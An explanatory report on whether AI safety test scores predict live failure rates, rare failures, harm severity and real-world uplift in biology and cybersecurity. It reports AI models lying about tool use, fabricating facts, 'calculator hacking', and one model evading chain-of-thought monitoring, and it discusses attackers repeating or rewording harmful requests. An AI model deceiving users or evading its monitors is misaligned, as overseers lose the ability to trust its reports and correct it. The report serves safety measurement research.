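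The formula counts every request in a category as one the model should refuse. Many of WildChat's sexual requests are presumably for harmless fiction, so the 1,150 measures exposure to a kind of content rather than the number of harms.

### Whether live requests fail at the same rate

The formula also assumes that live requests fail as often as benchmark items in the same category. The evidence is mostly against this. *NodeSyn* (2026), which presents a method for writing test questions, compared questions written that way with more generic synthetic ones on the same subjects. Two of the models tested failed about eight times as often on the method's questions about self-harm as on the generic ones, and over five times as often on those about medical advice. Neither set is a sample of live requests, so it's unclear which failure rate belongs in the formula.

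Even small changes in wording can change an estimate of risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% on the worst of the 25 versions. Picking the worst version exaggerates how much wording matters for an average user, but an attacker can also pick the wording most likely to get a harmful response.

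OpenAI's difficult test conversations come from real use, but Williams and colleagues found that changes in scores on them correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in live use only 54% of the time, even when they counted only types whose live rate changed by at least half. A representative sample of ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time.

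WildChat is also an imperfect stand-in for current traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new responses to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Failure rates were typically within a factor of about three of those in live traffic, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for six types of agent-related misbehaviour, because WildChat contains little agentic work.

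Calibrated frequencies are therefore order-of-magnitude estimates. A fivefold error would not change the conclusion that Claude 3 Haiku produces far more sexual content than self-harm content, but it could easily reverse the comparison between Opus and Llama.

### When a test finds no failures

If a model fails with probability p on each request, the chance of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, or approximately e^(−Np). This falls to 5% when Np is about 3, so after no failures in N trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N.

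A model that passes all 5,000 items of a benchmark could thus still have a failure rate as high as 0.06%, or 600 failures in a million similar requests. To bring this limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests models on school mathematics, gives an upper limit of 5.3 per million after a million trials without a failure. That limit is higher than 3 per million because it corresponds to a one-sided confidence level of 99.5% rather than 95%.

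Other industries also need failure rates too low to confirm by testing alone. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) cites the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could fly the 3 billion accident-free hours needed to show this, so engineers have to rely partly on knowing how aircraft parts fail. Developers of language models know much less about how their models fail.

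The limit of 3/N also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/N. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 3,000 false flags in 3 million trials that someone would have to check.

A developer can multiply an estimated failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this separately for several definitions of failure. This is sensible because a small difference between definitions can add hundreds of incidents at a million requests.

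### Persistent attackers

The expected number of failures is the right quantity when many users each ask once. But someone who needs the model to fail only once can keep trying. If each attempt independently has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, this chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

This calculation requires every attempt to have the same 1% chance of success. A benchmark score would also be 1% if one request in 100 always succeeded and the others never did. Someone who repeated a randomly chosen request 100 times would then have only a 1% chance of succeeding.

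Angell and colleagues provide data on which picture is more accurate. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small models 10,000 times each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one in 10,000 attempts at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
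| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Of the requests to Olmo, 82% never succeeded in 10,000 attempts. If every request had a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded, so the simple formula greatly overstates what repetition alone achieves against that model. Repetition clearly does make more requests succeed, though, and the two models that tied at 1.6% ended up ten percentage points apart.

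Some of these successes may be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, then with 10,000 responses per request it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if every response were safe. Olmo's result suggests that the judge made such mistakes much less often, at least on Olmo's responses.

Real attackers may succeed more or less often than in this experiment. They can reword a request after each refusal, which should work better than repeating it. But the provider may ban them, and attackers without expertise may not be able to tell correct instructions from wrong ones.

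### Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, presents a method for forecasting failures too rare to appear in a small test. A model may refuse a request every time it is tested and still have a small probability of answering it. The method estimates this probability for each test request, measures how the highest probability grows with the number of requests, and extends the trend to larger numbers of requests.

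To do this, they convert each probability p into −log(−log p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest values, plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests typically has a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 4.6% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 13% chance.

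The main check used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute errors were below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

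Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues looked for useful instructions anywhere in the response, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. All the checks cover deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and "deployment" requests from the same source and assumed that attackers do not adapt, so the method accounts for the scale of deployment but not for differences between test and live requests.

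Measuring a small probability directly takes many responses. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by using importance sampling, which takes responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for how much likelier that version was to write them. If 200 of 500 responses are harmful, and the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each harmful one, the estimate for the original is (200 / 500) / 1,000 = 0.04%. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, and the results generally matched those from 10,000 responses sampled from the original model.

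That comparison can't validate much smaller estimates, such as one in a million for Phi-4, because 10,000 ordinary responses would usually contain no failures at that rate. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison. They successfully forecast the risk of "unseen" requests, but they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of nearly every original request probably ended up on both sides of the split.

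Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights and a good unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for an unsafe version by sampling only from the original model and repeatedly shifting effort to the half-written responses that seem most likely to end in failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates from conditions in which failures are more common, and includes a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 responses for comparison. Even that count has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 16, so it is uncertain by a factor of about two.

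Researchers also need a fair way to score such forecasts, because errors on a logarithmic scale become infinite if a method estimates a probability of exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits release decisions.

### How severe the failures are

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks. Only 36 grade the severity of failures, and the designers justify the grades for only 14. The others rely on the designers' judgement or on ratings from a language model. One reason is that designers rarely see what happens after a harmful response, so they usually can't check the grades against real outcomes. The same response may also be harmless to one user and dangerous to another.

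Even a sensible ranking of failures doesn't show how much worse one grade is than the next. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues worked with experts to convert a clinical scale with levels 0 to 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose model A has 30 failures at level 1 and model B has 8 at level 3. With these weights, A scores 3 and B scores 8, so B is worse. Equally spaced weights (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) would raise A's score to 10 and leave B's at 8, making A worse.

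In the same trial, the estimated burden of potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5. The difference comes mainly from their estimated shares of users, which were 59% and 3% respectively. The same share of each model's responses (12.5%) fell short of "good". The burden is more useful than that share to a regulator deciding where to look first, but it is misleading as support for a comparison claim because it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is the more dangerous model.

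Money provides a more natural scale. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly copyright liability of a platform that receives 3.65 million requests. They combine a 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench's copyright items, a 1% share of requests that use jailbreaks, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit and a typical award of $31,591:

0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000

They round this to $10,000 and call it illustrative. The 1% covers jailbreaks of every kind, because nobody knows how many concern copyright. The award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which describes a typical case, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high and the expected liability is about $180,000. A few extreme cases account for most of the expected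 loss, and the size of a typical award doesn't reflect them.

### Estimating the whole chain for cyberattacks

The most ambitious attempts to estimate expected harm from a benchmark score come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began with a single step, in which a criminal group tries to create and deploy malware. They told security experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI, then asked how that chance would change if a model could solve particular exercises from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

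The wide range came largely from a disagreement between two discussion groups about what the score meant. One group thought that a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that isolated exercises have little in common with the messy work of building real malware. More precise Cybench scores would not settle this disagreement. The sample was also tiny. Only seven experts answered every question, and the analysis left out two who had misunderstood it.

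*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) extended the method to nine kinds of attack. For each kind, it multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the expected damage would rise about fivefold (1.5⁴ = 5.1). Uncertainty also compounds. If each of the four estimates could independently be off by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of about nine.

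The results suggest that the AI systems of 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. However, human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated experts for the other eight. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The apparent decreases in the other two scenarios may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which excluded the extreme losses that raise an average.

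Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right, because few recorded harms can be traced to AI and there is little to check the estimates against. The models are more useful for locating disagreements. In the scenario that human experts assessed, the experts disagreed much less about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, none of which a benchmark measures.

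## How well test results predicted behaviour in live use

The failure rate is probably the easiest number in a risk calculation to check after release, because a developer can count failures in live conversations. Williams and colleagues did this for several OpenAI models in a June 2026 study and compared the results with two kinds of forecast, one from the fixed tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards and one from a simulation based on real conversations. The simulation was much better than the fixed tests at predicting the direction of large changes, but its estimates of the rates were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same.

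### How the simulation works

Deployment simulation reuses conversations that people had with an older model:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
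4. A language model grades each reply for every listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, and the researchers freeze the grading instructions.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's live replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asked the older model for a packing list, got one, and then asked how much the luggage would weigh. The new model receives this conversation and answers only the last question. The grader might check whether the new model claims to have looked up weights that it made up.

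The simulation is only an approximation, because in real use the new model would also have written the packing list. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 types of behaviour. Eleven are types of harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty or poor conduct, such as lying about tool use.

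The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the live results. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective, so they are weaker evidence.

### Predicting which behaviours would become more common

The fixed tests use the difficult prompts described earlier, which come from real conversations that older models handled badly. Williams and colleagues consider these tests a strong example of traditional testing. If a new model gives more unsafe replies than its predecessor to the prompts about hate, the test predicts that hateful replies will become more common in live use.

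The test covers nine types of harmful content, so three releases give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Change in live rate | Comparisons | Direction correct: difficult prompts | Direction correct: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| At least 1.5 times, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| At least 1.5 times, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
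| **All changes of at least 1.5 times** | **13** | **7** | **12** |
| Smaller changes | 14 | 9 | 8 |

Seven correct out of 13 is 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 77%. A developer who relied on the difficult prompts would have had little basis for predicting whether a particular type of harm would rise or fall, though this result doesn't show that the prompts are useless.

The simulation was right in all seven cases that the difficult prompts got right, and in five more. Three of those five concern extremism. Every model had a 0% failure rate on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as a miss. This seems fair, because the live rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4. But the miss came from saturation rather than a prediction in the wrong direction. Without the extremism cases, the difficult prompts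 were right in seven out of ten cases and the simulation in nine.

The simulation's success with extremism may also have been due to chance. Its estimated rates never exceeded 1.9 per 100,000 replies, so they probably depend on a handful of flagged replies.

Scores on the difficult prompts also tended to rise or fall together across types of content. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on eight of the nine types, all except extremism, and GPT-5.2 then did better than GPT-5.1 on the same eight. Someone reading the scores would have concluded that GPT-5.1 was less safe than GPT-5 on all eight. In live use, it produced more hate, harassment, violence and sexual content involving minors, but it produced less sexual content overall and gave less help with violent and non-violent wrongdoing. The rate for self-harm barely changed. The simulation made a similar mistake once, when it predicted that all nine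 rates would fall with GPT-5.2, but three rose, one of them only slightly.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. That figure applies only to the 13 large changes, and nobody knows before release which changes will be large. Across all 27 comparisons, predictions from the simulation were correct 20 times (74%) and those from the difficult prompts 16 times (59%). Focusing on large changes still makes sense, because some of the small ones are probably noise and a developer loses little by predicting them wrongly.

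### Predicting how often behaviours would occur

Models fail far more often on tests of difficult prompts than in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 15.9% of the difficult prompts about hate, but the grader flagged only 0.038% of its live replies for hate. The test rate was about 400 times the live rate for hate and nearly 1,300 times for violence, so a developer can't estimate live rates by dividing every test score by the same number.

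Williams and colleagues instead fitted a separate line for each type of content, relating the logarithm of the test failure rate to the logarithm of the live failure rate. They fitted each line to the three earlier models, then applied it to GPT-5.4's scores. Three points are very few for fitting a line, though a developer with only a few previous releases would hardly have more.

The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies. The difficult prompts cover only harmful content, so some cells are empty.

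| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, from difficult prompts | GPT-5.4, from simulation | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

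Non-violent wrongdoing is the clearest example of a good test score that did not mean a low failure rate in live use. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of the difficult prompts, down from 7.7% for its predecessor. The fitted line predicted that such failures would nearly disappear in live use, but their rate barely changed.

The simulation's estimates were better than those from the difficult prompts for six of the nine types of content (p = 0.047). This result is only suggestive, and Williams and colleagues do not present the comparison as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the live results. The correction made their own method look less impressive.

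The simulation did not significantly outperform the simplest forecast, which was that each rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The forecasts registered before release did not significantly outperform that simplest forecast either (p = 0.64).

Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between the two models, and that a persistent bias in the simulation mattered most for those behaviours. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when only large changes are included, so this figure makes the simulation look better than it would to someone deciding whether to release a model.

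The same caution applies to the correlation between forecast and live rates, which was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. Much of it reflects stable differences between behaviours, since models fabricate facts far more often than they produce extremist content. For GPT-5.4, the live rates had a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulated rates and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the simulation, but assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would also have produced a median error of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4.

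The simulation is more useful when behaviour changes. The rate of lies about tools roughly tripled with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer who assumed no change would have missed the increase, and none of the difficult prompts tested for it.

### Why some forecasts were wrong

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

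Williams and colleagues measured two possible sources of error separately. The simulated environment might differ from the real product, so they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared its simulated rates with its live ones. Users might also talk to the new model about different things, so they compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates on those conversations with its simulated rates on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment.

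The environment caused most of the large errors. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. That would be good news, because a developer can improve its software more easily than predict what users will ask, but this explanation still needs confirmation from later releases. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel, so fixing one could occasionally make a forecast worse.

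Before a release, developers can check the simulated environment by simulating their current model and comparing the results with its live behaviour, but this doesn't show how users will respond to the new model.

Live rates also change while a model is in use. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt and other adjustments. Even an accurate forecast could therefore soon be out of date, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts were checked against only two weeks of traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available.

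The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated replies would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it is a single retrospective case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

An audit of about 700,000 live conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new type of misalignment. A behaviour that occurred 2.86 times per 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, which is harder to verify than the sampling calculation.

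### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

Testing on WildChat conversations could also reveal problems specific to one model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on them at a rate similar to that in live use, even though the conversations took place years before the behaviour existed.

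WildChat results were less reliable for comparing similar models. Williams and colleagues found that these results correctly predicted which of two GPT-5-series models would do better in live use 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models separately for each type of misbehaviour. The rankings from WildChat and from live use had an average correlation of 0.57.

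The 37-fold larger errors for agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, are hard to interpret. Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of only 3.6 across all eight types of misalignment, six of which are agent-related. Both figures can be right only if they are different kinds of average, so a few very large errors may account for much of the 37. The pattern is still plausible, because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, so few would give a model a long task that it could falsely claim to have finished.

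Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI's grader used to judge whether the model was being deceptive. Hiding the chain of thought raised the average error for misalignment from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

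### A synthetic test that produced the same ranking

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They gave the models 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment audits. Petri tests models in multi-turn conversations, using scenarios that another model generates (Anthropic, *Petri 2.0*, 2026). It targets serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight, so its scenarios are quite unlike ordinary chat.

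Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll had to use release dates to infer some of the model names in the published Petri chart, but a few mistakes would be more likely to weaken the agreement than to create it.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations for the close match between Petri's scores and the results from ordinary prompts. Ordinary conversations might contain a general signal of safety that also predicts how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, common failures, such as making things up or refusing the wrong requests, might largely determine Petri's overall score. The match would then show that both methods measure general quality, but it would be little evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation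 is right. The second seems more likely, because 10,000 ordinary prompts would contain few opportunities for the serious misbehaviour that Petri tests for.

The models' ages may also contribute to the agreement between the two methods. Newer models tended to score as better aligned on both, and any two measures that improve over time will rank old and new models similarly. Comparing only models released at about the same time could test this.

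Using an OpenAI model as the judge might bias the results towards OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The agreement with Petri, which comes from a competitor, is better evidence that the bias was small.

This is fairly good evidence that a synthetic test can support a comparison claim about models' overall behaviour in chat. It is only indirect evidence about live use, because Sheahan and Carroll had no private traffic from other companies to compare with either ranking. The much weaker results within OpenAI's own series also suggest that it is easier to rank a varied group of models by a single overall score than to tell which of two successive versions will produce more of one type of harm. Release decisions often depend on the second kind of comparison.

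### Traffic and behaviour outside the study

Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through the API or Codex. Someone planning a serious crime might well prefer a temporary chat or refuse that permission, so the excluded traffic could contain a different mix of misuse. The results are also less relevant to companies that build products on OpenAI's models with their own system prompts and tools.

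The same grader labelled the simulated and the live replies. This makes the comparison consistent, but the grader's mistakes can also make a forecast look accurate. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 in every 100,000 safe replies, those mistakes could account for most of GPT-5.4's measured self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000, both in the simulation and in live use. If it missed half of the real cases in both, the forecast could match the measured live rate exactly while both were half the true rate.

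Deception could become harder for the grader to detect as models change. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. If the grader missed deception equally often before and after release, the forecast would understate it and the live data would appear to confirm the forecast.

The study also provides little evidence about catastrophic misuse. None of the 20 behaviours specifically concerns biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues recommend continuing to use targeted tests for rare and severe dangers.

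Past conversations are also a poor guide to new kinds of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trained for long-running tasks and used internally at OpenAI. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and safeguards. Old chat conversations would probably not have revealed these failures either, because they rarely let models persist with a task for so long.

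Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, well before anyone tests the final version. A forecast made just before public release would come too late for those risks.

OpenAI has tried to address this by simulating its own staff's use of coding agents. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 such sessions, using a language model to imitate the responses of the agents' tools. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past work, its rates of misbehaviour were close to its rates in real use. Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often in most categories, but did not report whether it did. OpenAI included a forecast from internal coding traffic in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026)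 listed deployment simulation among its methods, with static tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

Both studies' comparisons with live rates use only OpenAI's own models and traffic. Hsu and Arnesen, who found that all six models behaved worse in tests than in live use, also used OpenAI's safety tests. Another developer's tests might predict live behaviour better or worse, and Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to find out how well public data predict their own models' behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week outside review in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

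## How well capability scores predicted what people could do

Live traffic shows how often a model misbehaves, but it rarely shows what people do with its answers. For dangerous capabilities, developers have mostly inferred this from the model's test scores. Several research groups have now checked that inference by comparing what people achieved when they were given a model with what others achieved without one. In biology and medicine, the models of 2024 and 2025 helped people with practical tasks less than their high scores suggested. In cybersecurity, the results changed within months as models began to do the work themselves.

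### A model's own score and uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of laboratory questions correctly, while novices answer 30% with the internet alone and 50% with the internet and the model. The uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.67. Neither figure can be calculated from the model's 80%, which doesn't measure what people could already do or how well they use the model. Someone may omit a detail the model needed, choose the wrong answer from several it offered, or carry out a correct instruction badly. People can also improve on the model's answers, for example by noticing that one makes no sense and asking again.

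A randomised uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model. Both groups usually have internet access, because an attacker would too. If the groups are large enough, a big difference between their results is probably due to the model rather than chance. Such a trial can serve as a reference standard for a capability benchmark, though safer tasks stand in for the most dangerous ones.

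### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks: pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a type of virus that is common in gene therapy and isn't known to cause disease.

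The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. All had four hours of training in using language models. A statistician then assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues chose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their scores on biology benchmarks. One of these benchmarks was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial's results better reflect how much the models could help than how much they would have helped a member of the public.

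| Result | With models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
| Grew the cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Grew the cells, among people who met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The core sequence was the main outcome, and the models made no detectable difference to it. The last row is the strongest evidence of a benefit, but it is fairly weak because it comes from one of several tasks and excludes people who dropped out. Having a model might have affected who dropped out.

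Participants with AI models did get further through the procedures. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of participants with models than without them reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

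After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate reduction, no effect and more than a doubling.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, so its p-value of 0.76 is poor evidence that the models gave no help.

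The trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The ratio of the completion rate with a model to the rate with the internet alone has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, a ratio of 2.62 would mean that about 17% of novices finish with a model. Whether that counts as large depends on the threshold in the target condition. A fivefold increase looks very unlikely for these models and participants, but the trial doesn't rule out a 1.5-fold increase, which might still matter if many people were trying.

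Forecasters had expected many more people to succeed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected forecasts from 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence with the internet alone and 27% with models. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 participants would have been about one in a million.

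However, the median forecasts imply a ratio of 27/12 = 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The trial therefore contradicted the forecasts of how many novices would succeed much more clearly than the forecast of how much models would help. This may be why the forecasters revised their estimates of biological risk only slightly, with their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 falling from 0.3% to 0.2%.

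### Why high-scoring models helped so little

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that much of the trouble began before the hands-on lab work. A popular explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only through practice, but this may not account for the earlier trouble. The explanation does fit with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model, since a video can show how to handle cells.

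A team from SecureBio and the research institute RAND reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked at one step of the DNA task that needs only a computer, choosing which fragments to join and by what method. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the correct fragments and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that about four in five had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

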